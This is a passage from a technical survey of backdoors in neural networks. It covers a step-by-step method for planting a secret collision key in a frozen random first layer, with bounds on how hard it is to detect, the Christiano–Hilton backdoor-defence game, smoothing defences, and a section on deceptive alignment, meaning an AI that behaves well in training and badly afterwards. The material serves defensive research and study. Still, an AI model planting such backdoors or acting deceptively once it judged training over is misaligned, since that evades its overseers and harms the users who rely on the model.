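The first constraint is that A has independent standard Gaussian entries, that m is much smaller than n, and that training does not change A. After rescaling, A nearly preserves all the distances between points in any set that was chosen without looking at A and whose size is at most exponential in m. This follows from a 1984 lemma of William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss. If A reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, the distance between two given pictures typically changes by about 4%. A random first layer is therefore reasonable but uncommon. Practitioners normally train the first layer, and most image classifiers start with small filters that slide across the picture instead of a dense matrix.

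The second constraint is that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. For some positive numbers ℓ and L, and any two lists u and v,

ℓ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖.

This excludes plain ReLU units, which turn all negative numbers into zero. Bogdanov and colleagues use "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead. It also excludes any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, which rules out an ordinary classifier that ends in ten class scores. The theorem is better suited to embedding models, which turn an input into a long list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists.

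The upper limit in this constraint keeps the key holder's two outputs close together, and ordinary networks have some such limit. The lower limit is needed only to prove that outsiders cannot find pairs of different inputs with similarly close outputs. If a customer adds a ten-class output layer, the key still works, but outsiders hardly need it to find such pairs, because two quite different shirts may get nearly the same scores.

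The third constraint is that inputs are whole numbers of limited size. This restriction is mild for images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, but the security of the backdoor depends on it. Because A has more columns than rows, anyone who knows A can use elementary linear algebra to find a non-zero v with Av = 0. If the network accepted arbitrary real numbers, they could add v to an input without changing the output.

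### Choosing the key before the matrix

The case m = 1 shows why planting a key is easier than finding one. The first layer is then a list of n random numbers, and the key is a choice of plus or minus for each number that makes the sum nearly zero. This splits the list into two groups with almost equal totals. The best known fast method for finding such a split, published by Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp in 1982, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. As the list grows, its error shrinks much more slowly than that of the best possible split. Someone planting a key avoids this search by choosing the split first and then the numbers.

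For larger m, the same signs have to work for every row of A at once. The dishonest trainer proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the key z, a vector of n random signs, each +1 or −1.
2. For each row, draw a small number b from a Gaussian distribution with variance n, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n.
3. Draw the row a from the standard Gaussian distribution, subject to the condition a·z = b.

In an honest row, a·z is typically about √n in size, so κ measures how much smaller the planted values are. The third step is equivalent to drawing an honest row and adding the right multiple of z, which changes each weight by only about 1/√n. For n = 784 that is 0.036, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

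To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds z to the input. Because Az is close to zero, A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost Ax, so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers and return nearly the same output. Two inputs with nearly the same output are called a collision. In an image, z changes each pixel by only one step out of 255, which few people would notice. The key holder can also add 50z, which covers the image in heavy grain but makes the small change in Ax only 50 times as large.

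The key gives narrow control because it only produces pairs of inputs that differ by a multiple of one fixed pattern. It cannot, for example, make a picture of a shoe match a picture of a shirt. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the key by subtraction, as with the random Fourier feature backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could obtain other or stronger kinds of control in the same way.

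### Counting the possible keys

Since each step of the sampler uses the correct conditional distribution, one might expect the backdoored matrix to be exactly Gaussian. It isn't, because some matrices have more possible keys than others. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors z for which every entry of Az lies between −κ√n and κ√n. The sampler can reach A through any of these keys, so a matrix with twice as many possible keys comes up twice as often, relative to honest sampling. If ρ₀ is the density of honest matrices and ρ₁ the density of backdoored ones, then

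ρ₁(A) = ρ₀(A) · N(A)/E[N],

where E[N] is the average number of keys in an honest matrix. If every matrix had the same number of keys, the two distributions would be identical. The rest of the proof shows that N(A) rarely strays far from its average.

A fixed sign vector works for one row with probability q, about 0.8κ when κ is small, so the average number of keys is E[N] = 2^n · q^m. If κ is a suitable constant times 2^(−n/m), honest matrices have many possible keys on average. If κ is much smaller, they almost always have none, and the argument fails.

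To measure the variation, Bogdanov and colleagues compute E[N²], the expected number of pairs of keys. The overlap between two sign vectors z and z′ is ρ = z·z′/n. If z works for a row, z′ also works for it with probability at most q/√(1 − ρ²). Pairs that are almost identical or almost opposite are too rare to matter at this κ. Without them, the ratio E[N²]/E[N]² is at most the average of (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2). For two random sign vectors, ρ² is about 1/n, so the ratio is roughly 1 + m/(2n). The total variation distance is then of order √(m/n), although the published bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

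The variation comes mainly from pairs of keys that are almost perpendicular. Each such pair is only weakly related, but nearly all pairs are of this kind. Pairs of similar keys are more strongly related, because a matrix that nearly cancels z also nearly cancels anything close to it, but they are too rare to contribute as much.

The proof also has to show that collisions are hard to find in the backdoored matrix, because the customer receives that matrix and the hardness assumption covers only honest ones. The bound on E[N²] implies that if an outsider's algorithm finds collisions in backdoored matrices with probability p, it finds them in honest ones with probability at least about p². An algorithm that worked 1% of the time on backdoored matrices would therefore work at least about 0.01% of the time on honest ones, which the assumption rules out.

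### An advantage that an auditor can add up

A trapdoored point Q in Dual EC has exactly the same distribution as an honest one because the group it comes from is symmetric. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that hash functions built from number theory have a similar symmetry, which keeps the number of solutions constant. A neural network computes with real numbers and maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs, so the number of keys varies, which a tester can exploit.

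As with the sparse spikes, the test adds up the squares of all the entries of A. A backdoored row has almost no component along z, so its squared length averages about n − 1 instead of n. The total over all m rows is therefore about m lower than for an honest matrix. The honest total has a standard deviation of √(2mn), so the difference is about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If the first layer has m = 1,000 outputs, the shortfall is 0.058 standard deviations, and the best cutoff gives the tester an advantage of about 0.02. This is almost no evidence about a single model, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An auditor who combined the totals from about 2,700 models trained independently by the same provider would see a shift of three standard deviations. For n = 784 and m = 256, the advantage on one model is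 about 0.16, and 55 models are enough to produce the same shift. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test, even one with unlimited computing power, can improve on this one by more than a logarithmic factor.

The trainer also needs a new key for each model. Suppose the trainer used the same key z in four models with 256 rows each. Together the models would have 1,024 rows, more than the 784 columns, and z would be the only direction along which every row has an unusually small component. An auditor could find z with standard linear algebra.

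### Backdoor strength

Strength compares what the key holder can do with what anyone else can do. Let δ₀ be the largest distance between the two outputs when the key holder activates the backdoor. Let δ₁ be a distance that outsiders cannot reach: no efficient algorithm, even with all the weights, finds two different allowed inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. The strength is δ₁/δ₀, and the backdoor is meaningful only if this exceeds 1. (By this standard, the random Fourier feature backdoor fails.)

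For a backdoored first layer followed by any g that meets the second constraint, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength is at least about

(ℓ/L) · 2^(n/m) / √(nm),

ignoring a constant and a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of m one cares to name. The term 2^(n/m) comes from how small the trainer can make Az. The later layers reduce the guarantee through ℓ/L. With leaky ReLUs of slope 0.01, each layer of units can reduce it by a factor of 100, and weight matrices that stretch some directions more than others reduce it further.

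For the photograph above, 2^(n/m) is about 2 × 10^45 and the bound is about 10^41. With ten leaky layers whose weight matrices are perfectly even, the bound would still be about 10^21. The bound is very large when the first layer compresses its input about 150 times, but it falls exponentially as the compression decreases.

The case m = 1 gives an even larger bound, close to 2^n, but a network that reduces its whole input to one number at the first step is of little use.

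### Why outsiders cannot find a collision

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't protect against someone who chooses the inputs after seeing A. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation for inputs whose entries are whole numbers between −B and B. There are so many such inputs that A must shrink some of them by a factor of about B^(−n/m). The paper gives evidence that efficient algorithms can find inputs that A shrinks by a factor of about √(m/n)/B, but not inputs that it shrinks much more.

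For sign vectors, this is a known problem called the symmetric binary perceptron. Possible keys exist for κ as small as about 2^(−n/m), but the best efficient algorithms find them only down to about √(m/n). When n/m = 150, these limits are about 7 × 10^−46 and 0.08.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that this gap is real if standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case. They show how to use a perceptron solver to find short vectors in any lattice:

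1. Start with a basis of long vectors for an m-dimensional lattice, and draw n wide Gaussian vectors.
2. Write each Gaussian vector in terms of the basis and keep only the fractional parts of the coefficients. If the Gaussians are wide enough, these fractions are almost perfectly random, whatever the lattice was, and they form the matrix A.
3. Ask the solver for signs that make the signed sum of the columns of A nearly zero.
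4. Apply the same signs to the original Gaussian vectors. Their signed sum lies very close to a lattice point, and that point is shorter than the basis vectors.

Repeating this gives shorter and shorter vectors. The argument also works if the solver may use zeros as well as signs, and if it succeeds only occasionally. (The published version adds a step because the perceptron problem uses Gaussian entries, not fractions.)

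In their abstract, Bogdanov and colleagues give the hardness of LWE as their assumption. LWE is the problem of solving noisy linear equations, and it also underlies the random Fourier feature backdoor. Someone who has small whole numbers x with Ax close to zero can tell these equations from random ones, because using x to combine them almost cancels the secret and leaves only a little noise.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan need n to be a large power of m for their near-exact threshold, and leave open the case where n is a fixed multiple of m, as with n = 784 and m = 256. The backdoor theorem needs only a cruder bound, which carries over to smaller n because a search that succeeds on a few columns also succeeds on many by putting zeros everywhere else. But these results describe what happens as the sizes grow, and don't establish how long an attack on a layer with 784 inputs would take.

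### A clothing model with 784 inputs

To show that the constraints are workable, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 784, and the frozen first layer has m = 256 outputs. A penalty during training kept the later weight matrices from stretching some directions much more than others.

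A linear classifier using the finished embeddings classified about 89% of test pictures correctly. Purely linear models reach at most 84%, so the trained layers contribute something, though ordinary convolutional networks score well over 90%. The researchers scaled up z to make the change visible. This would have pushed black and white pixels out of range, so they first made all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. Accuracy fell because the greyer pictures differ from those in training, not because of the backdoor.

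They report that the key can bring the embeddings of an altered picture and its original orders of magnitude closer together than the embeddings of other pictures in the same category. How close depends on κ, and they leave the total variation distance for specific values of κ to future work.

The theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size. The compression ratio n/m is 3.06, so 2^(n/m) is only 8.4. Dividing by √(784 × 256) = 448 gives a strength of 0.019, which the later layers reduce further. The statistical guarantee is also weak, since √(m/n) is 0.57.

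With κ = 2^(−n/m), an outsider can beat the key holder on a layer of this size, so the problem isn't just a loose proof. KernelRound, a method from the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, finds an exact real solution of Av = 0 and rounds it to whole numbers. If the outsider first scales v up until its largest entries are about 127, rounding leaves a difference of about 130 in the values that reach the second layer. A random pattern of the same length would cause a difference of about 18,000. The key holder's pattern of that length, 40z, causes a difference of about 1,200, so the outsider's collision is about ten times closer.

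A much smaller κ reverses this, and nothing stops the trainer from choosing one. But then the proof of statistical undetectability no longer applies.

### Searching for collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues tested how hard it is to find collisions on single random layers with 100 inputs. They planted a key and ran three simple searches for a competing vector with entries −1, 0 and 1. One picked the shortest column of A, and the other two, Cool and KernelRound, came from the 2025 paper. The table compares the length of Az for the key with the best length any search found. The published lengths appear to be divided by √n, which doesn't affect the ratios. The last column is the theorem's bound for a single layer, ignoring constants.

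| Outputs m | Length for the key | Best length found by search | Ratio | Strength from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.03 | 2 × 10^8 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.09 | 3 × 10^8 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.13 | 4 × 10^8 | 0.2 |

They describe the strength as roughly 10^9, which matches the shortest-column search. Cool did better, bringing the figure down to a few hundred million.

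The measured strength exceeds the bound by so much because the planted κ is about 10^−10, while the theorem requires it to be around 2^(−n/m), which is between 0.001 and 0.1 here. With κ this small, the expected number of keys in an honest matrix is below 10^−70. A tester with unlimited time could therefore try all 2^100 sign vectors and identify a backdoored matrix with near certainty, so the statistical distance between backdoored and honest matrices is close to its maximum. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible, but have not proved, that no efficient test could tell them apart. The backdoor would then be computationally undetectable, like the earlier cryptographic constructions.

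A standard test of whether numbers follow a bell curve found no sign of tampering in any row of a backdoored matrix. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the test examines the spread of individual weights, which planting a key hardly changes.

The more relevant attack is lattice reduction. A very small κ makes the key an unusually short vector in a certain lattice, and the LLL algorithm is designed to find such vectors. The researchers ran LLL on layers with up to 50 inputs and n = (10/3)m. It failed to find the key whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3), or 10^−10 for m = 30. For layers with more than 50 inputs, they expect rounding errors to make LLL fail for any κ.

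The attack is probably stronger than that expectation implies. Lattice software can use as many digits as a calculation needs, and 100 dimensions is small for it. In the m = 30 case, the usual estimate for random lattices gives the shortest unrelated vector a length of roughly 2,000, while the key's vector has a length of about 10. Lattice reduction normally finds a vector that is this much shorter than the unrelated ones. The same estimate makes the failures with 50 inputs surprising, so someone should repeat the experiment with exact arithmetic before relying on it. Larger layers would be much harder to attack.

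### The key as proof of who trained a model

An honest trainer can use the same construction to provide evidence of where a model came from. The trainer plants z, keeps it secret, and later shows that Az is far smaller than any outsider could make it. Since nobody can efficiently find such a vector for a matrix they are given, whoever has one probably took part in choosing the matrix. Revealing z would let others make the same claim afterwards, so the trainer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a judge that they know a suitable z without disclosing it.

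This mark is harder to remove than a signature-based watermark, which a thief with the model's files can cut out along with its verifier. The mark in the first layer has no separate part to delete, and retraining the later layers does not change Az. Replacing the first layer would remove the mark, but the thief would then have to retrain the later layers.

The mark identifies only whoever chose the first layer. If a company publishes a random layer and someone else trains a network on top of it, the company's z still works.

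A thief can also add a second mark by choosing a new sign vector z′ and adjusting each row so that its dot product with z′ is close to zero. This changes the first layer's outputs by about 1/√n of their size, or 3.6% for n = 784, which would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. The thief could then produce a valid key for the altered copy. To settle the dispute, the original trainer would need evidence of having the weights first, such as a dated hash of the original file.

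A customer who accepts a model marked in this way also accepts a working backdoor. The vector that proves who trained the model is the same one that produces collisions, and the customer cannot check that the trainer will use it only as proof.

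## When a defender can win: backdoors and learnability

A customer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this easier task as a game and work out when the defender wins. This depends mainly on how hard it is to learn the relevant functions from examples. An efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn them, but no efficient method defends all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

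### The game

The functions in the game take n bits and return 0 or 1. They all belong to a class F that both players know, such as decision trees of a limited size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f at x\*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
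4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender must determine which.

The defender gets the function's complete description and can draw further inputs from D. By guessing, the defender wins half the time. The class F is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method for winning with at least that probability against every attacker.

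A defender who checks inputs as they arrive does not have to search for a trigger. In the signature-based model of Goldwasser and colleagues, nobody without the key can find an input that activates the backdoor. But once the attacker submits one, an auditor with the weights can see the verifier accept it.

The trigger x\* has to be random because otherwise the defender could not tell a backdoored function from an honest one. An attacker who could choose x\* could pick two functions that differ only there and use either one as the honest function. The defender would also fail if the attacker could only see x\* before choosing f. Suppose F contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose the f that returns 1 at x\*, and an f\* that returns 1 at some other random point. This would remove an existing backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f\*, the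 defender would see a function that returns 1 at one random point, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which case it was.

### Relearning a loan rule

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000,000, with every value equally likely. F contains every rule that approves incomes at or above some threshold, except that a rule may reverse its answers in one block of up to 100 consecutive incomes.

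The honest rule has a threshold of $500,000 and no block. The trigger, picked at random, is $217,304, and the attacker chooses a rule that also approves the 100 incomes from $217,300 to $217,399. The two rules differ on one income in 10,000, so ε = 1/10,000.

The defender receives the altered rule and an application with an income of $217,304, which the rule approves. To estimate what the honest rule would have answered, the defender proceeds as follows:

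1. Draw 2,000 random incomes and label them with the rule under suspicion.
2. Fit a new rule to these examples, adding a block only if the examples require one.
3. Apply the new rule to $217,304.
4. Do all this 101 times with fresh examples and take a majority vote.

In about 82% of rounds, none of the 2,000 incomes falls in the attacker's block, so the new rule is a plain threshold near $500,000 and refuses the application. In the other 18%, the new rule may copy part of the backdoor. The majority can approve the application only if that happens in at least 51 of the 101 rounds, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion. The majority therefore refuses an application that the delivered rule approves, and the defender raises the alarm. With the honest rule, a false alarm is likely only for incomes within a few dozen dollars of the threshold.

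The defence fails if the defender uses too much or too little data per round. With 100,000 examples, about ten would fall in the block, and nearly every round would produce a model with the backdoor. With only 20, the new threshold would typically be off by tens of thousands of dollars. A moderate number works because it is enough to learn the ordinary rule but usually too few to include any examples from the block.

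### VC dimension and unlimited computing power

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class F is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which F can produce every possible pattern of labels. The loan rules have VC dimension 3, because they can label three neighbouring incomes in all eight ways, but given four incomes in rising order, no rule can approve the first and third and refuse the second and fourth.

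Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing power, some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. These bounds apply unless they fall below 1/2, the probability of winning by guessing. For the loan rules, they are 99.55% and 99.99%. The defender can therefore win almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

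The defender's method generalizes the one above and is adapted from a 2022 paper by Steve Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data. It relies on a 1994 result that a learner with m − 1 examples can predict the label of a new random input with an error of at most d/m. With m set to about 1/(5ε), at most a fifth of the rounds include an input on which f and f\* disagree.

For the upper limit, the attacker uses d inputs that F can label in every possible way. One input has most of the probability, and each of the others has probability ε. The attacker labels the others at random to make f, then flips the label of whichever one is randomly drawn as the trigger. Since every labelling was equally likely, the flipped one is just as likely as the original, and the defender can only guess when the trigger is one of these d − 1 inputs.

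For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanies the paper. With a billion parameters, the theorem guarantees the defender a better than 50% chance of winning only if ε is below about one in 30 billion. Backdoors that fire by accident with probability 2^−100 easily meet that condition. But the 1994 learner takes exponential time, so this theorem shows only that the defender has enough information to win.

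### Efficient learners and efficient defences

If F has an efficient learner, the defence can be efficient too. The usual definition of learning here is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. For any distribution and any function in F, a PAC learner takes a polynomial number of random labelled examples and, with high probability, returns a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. The defender replaces the slow learner with this one and votes as before. For 99% confidence, the general proof uses 922 rounds, many more than the loan example needs. The attacker's ε must also be below some inverse polynomial in n, because otherwise even a defender with unlimited computing power might not succeed.

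Defence does not always require learning. In a class of 2^n random functions, with very high probability, every pair disagrees on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no valid f\*, and the defender wins by never reporting a backdoor. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn such functions. This example is artificial, so Christiano and colleagues suggested a possible natural one: circuits of logarithmic depth, which are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption. Whether an efficient defence exists for them appears to be still open.

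Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't require retraining from scratch. The defender picks a random function close to the delivered one, with a probability that falls exponentially as the two disagree more, and compares their answers on the live input. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. For a neural network, adding Gaussian noise to the weights might approximate this random choice. They think this approach is more promising against real backdoors, partly because it needs only one draw, but they did not test it.

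### Reading the depth of a decision tree

For decision trees, the defender can win without learning anything. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^−k, so a tree needs a very deep leaf to single out a very rare input.

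Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change fewer than one input in 10 billion. The defender raises the alarm if the live input reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. In an honest tree, a random input reaches such a leaf with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−17, or about 0.8%.

The leaf that x\* reaches in f has a different label from the one it reaches in f\*, so f and f\* disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If the leaves have depths a and b, these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. That fraction must be less than one in 10 billion, so a + b is at least 34. Since x\* was random, a is almost certainly 16 or less. In that case b is at least 18, so the defender raises the alarm and catches the backdoor.

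This check takes no longer than running the tree once. However, the proof holds only for uniformly random inputs, and real loan applications are far from uniform.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer. An obvious extension to Boolean formulas would flag an input if it gives some gate a combination of values that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this defence. It differs from a simple formula with no backdoor on exactly one input, yet every gate receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. The defender might first have to rewrite the formula in a more revealing form, and nobody has shown how to do that in general.

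### Circuits that no efficient method can defend

The result for circuits uses a pseudorandom function, which assigns each input a bit that looks random to anyone without its key K. In some of these functions, one can "puncture" the key at a chosen input x\*. The punctured key still gives the right bit everywhere else, but reveals nothing useful about the bit at x\*. The proof compares three circuits, all of them obfuscated:

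- f computes the function with the full key K.
- An intermediate circuit uses the punctured key and has the correct bit for x\* written into it.
- f\* is the same as the intermediate circuit but has the wrong bit written in.

The first two programs give the same output on every input, so obfuscation hides which is which. The last two differ only in the hard-coded bit, and recognising the wrong bit would require predicting the function's value at x\* from the punctured key. An efficient defender who receives f\* and x\* can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

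This hides the backdoor better than the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues do. Someone who obtained an activated input for one of those networks could change one digit of the secret seed and would probably see the output revert. Here the labels of neighbouring inputs already look random, so a sudden change doesn't reveal a backdoor. For the same reason, f would be useless as a loan classifier. The theorem rules out a defence that works for all circuits, but not one that works for the models people want to use.

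### Why the two sets of results are compatible

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender receives | A model | A model and one input |
| What the defender must decide | Whether the model has a backdoor | Whether this input is the trigger |
| What activates the backdoor | Any input, once the key holder has altered it | An input that chance draws from D |

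A defender can win the 2024 game even if it can never tell from an ordinary input that a model is backdoored. White-box undetectability therefore does not rule out a runtime defence, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves describe one that averages the model's answers over random changes to the input.

But the positive theorems do not defeat the 2022 backdoors either, because those theorems assume that the trigger is a typical input. In the random Fourier feature network, the key holder submits x + v, which is very unlikely under the data distribution D. A defender who relearned only the output weights would get the same wrong answer, because adding v flips every first-layer unit. Redrawing the first layer too would avoid this, but x + v is so far from the training data that the new network's answer would be close to a random guess.

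### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues wrote the paper mainly because of a different problem, deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because it recognises that it is being trained, and behaves badly once it finds clues that training is over. In a short talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explained that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour but give no strong guarantee about the worst case.

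In the analogy, f is a model that cooperates everywhere, f\* is the deceptive model, and x\* is an input with clues that training has ended. The training process takes the place of a human attacker, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

The theorem about VC dimension implies that a defender with unlimited computing power should win if ε is small, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that this defence would carry over to deceptive models. ε is probably small for such a model, because if it misbehaved on more than about 1/d of training inputs, it would do so repeatedly during training, and training would correct it. ARC's doubts have two other grounds. The clues that trigger a deceptive model's misbehaviour are not random, because they depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. And if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, relearning from its outputs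 could produce another.

The second objection applies to deception that ordinary training tends to produce, and has less force against a backdoor that someone planted by hand.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. But trained networks are hard to understand, so a deceptive mechanism could stay hidden without any cryptography. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the full key K could compute the correct bit at x\* and win immediately. Developers who watch a model throughout its training may have a similar advantage, and Hilton recommended looking for when the bad behaviour enters the model.

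### Replies and extensions

Kaneko argues that the obfuscation barrier disappears if the attacker can only poison training labels, because such an attacker never chooses f\* directly. Kaneko also tested three published attacks on language models, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other text with 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 84%, 80% and 88%. However, Kaneko's defender needs labelled triggers, so the result doesn't show that a defender with a single unlabelled input would win the 2024 game against a poisoned model.

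With only two labels, a defender who recognises the trigger also knows the answer the model would have given without the backdoor, because it must be the opposite of the one it gave. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study adversarial inputs in general. They find that detecting these inputs and correcting for them are equivalent for classification, but not for models that generate text or other content.

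Mechanistic anomaly detection is the broader experimental problem of detecting outputs that a model produces in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary backdoor detection, which usually assumes a rare word or pattern in the input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that many methods address only backdoors and few have aimed at the broader problem. Its own method checks how far a model's output can be attributed to trusted data. It tests this method on planted backdoors because researchers cannot reliably obtain models that became deceptive naturally, so success on these tests is subject to the weakness in the analogy that ARC pointed out.

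The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plans have moved towards studying the training process. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a method ARC hopes to develop that would detect structure as it enters the model during training, then use that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

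## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A customer can remove any backdoor, even an undetectable one, by discarding the suspect model and training a new one. The harder problem is making the delivered model safe at a much lower cost than training from scratch. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compares such a defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

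With the signature construction, comparing the cleaned model with the original exposes the backdoor only after an attacker submits a validly signed input, because a customer without the key cannot find such an input.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing as a defence. Instead of using the model's answer at x, the customer queries it at many random points around x and averages the results. For a model h with outputs between −1 and 1, the smoothed model is

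h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t),

where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The theorem gives two guarantees:

- For any two inputs x and y, the smoothed outputs differ by at most 3.84‖x − y‖/σ.
- The average error of h̃ is at most 2Lσ√d larger than that of h, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the true function.

The first guarantee holds for every h, even one with a malicious designer, because two nearby inputs have almost the same cloud of noisy copies. The published proof drops a term, but the bound is correct, and a standard calculation improves 3.84 to 0.80. The second guarantee requires the true function to change gradually and the inputs to be uniformly distributed over some region. The proof also treats everything outside that region as zero, so strictly it covers only functions that fade to zero at the edge. A customer who doubts these assumptions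 can still smooth the model and measure its accuracy on held-out data.

Suppose a loan score depends only on income x, in thousands of dollars from 0 to 200, and the true score is (x − 100)/100. The delivered model is correct except between 60.36 and 60.38, where it returns +1. An applicant who earns $60,000 should score −0.40 but can get +1 by reporting $60,370. With σ = 2, about 0.4% of the noisy copies of 60.37 land in the bad interval, so the smoothed score at 60.37 is −0.39. At most other incomes the score hardly changes, because averaging a straight line gives back the same line.

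Smoothing also erases narrow rules that belong in the model. If a subsidy entitled everyone earning between $60,000 and $61,000 to a loan, the smoothed model would still refuse an applicant earning $60,500, because only about 20% of the noisy copies of that income would fall in the range.

The number of queries does not depend on d, and the 2022 paper calls it constant, but it can still be large. Under the paper's bound, getting within 0.01 of the true average with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 queries per input, and getting within 0.1 takes about 1,060.

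For a classifier, the customer takes a majority vote over the noisy copies instead of an average. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, gives the standard guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If a fraction p of the noisy copies gets the winning label, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This bound is 2.33σ if 99% of the copies agree, but only 0.25σ if 60% do.

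### When the change is larger than the noise

Very faint noise disables a plain signature backdoor. If the signature is stored in the last binary digit of each of 512 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a probability below 10^−80 of leaving all 512 digits intact.

But the guarantee covers only changes that are small compared with σ, and Goldwasser and colleagues mention two ways an attacker who knows σ can plan for this. The attacker can design the backdoor around larger changes to the input, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover it from damaged digits. They say that the error-correcting version survives noise much smaller than the change to the input, though they do not work out a construction. The added redundancy also forces the attacker to alter more of the input, which someone may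 notice. The defender can respond by adding more noise, but this reduces the model's accuracy.

With photographs, the attacker has the advantage. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour picture by one step out of 255 is invisible, but if the values run from 0 to 1, the change has a length of 1.52. Even if the model gave 99% of noisy copies the same label, a guarantee against changes of that length would need noise with σ = 0.65, which would obscure the picture.

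The 2022 paper's example has a similar problem. In it, the model has average error ε, the true function has L at most d^(−3/4), and σ is set to εd^(1/4). The paper concludes that if the inputs are bits, an attacker must flip on the order of √d of them to change the smoothed output drastically. With ε = 0.05 and the published constants, the guarantee covers a single flip only once the input has about nine billion bits. The sharper constant reduces this to about 17 million.

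Smoothing also does little for two of the white-box constructions:

- **Random Fourier features.** The output of such a network is close to a coin toss once the noise has a length of about 1. Covering a key of length 6.3 takes a σ of at least 2.7, and with 64 coordinates that noise has a typical length of 22. It would destroy the classifier along with the backdoor.
- **Frozen random first layers.** In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, the key z satisfies Az ≈ 0, so A(x + z + t) is close to A(x + t) for every noise vector t. The smoothed outputs therefore coincide just as the original ones did. Smoothing keeps the outputs of nearby inputs close together, but does nothing to separate the outputs of distant ones.

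*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* does not test smoothing, but proposes measuring how much it lowers the real key's flip rate. The calculation above suggests that a low flip rate would mean little unless the researchers also reported the smoothed network's accuracy.

A customer can also try to disrupt the backdoor by changing the weights. A backdoor's signature verifier can be immune to gradient descent, but not to pruning. Choudhary and colleagues and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* tested further training on backdoored image classifiers, with mixed results, but those backdoors had not been proven undetectable at the strengths used.

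### A neighbourhood that is wrong throughout

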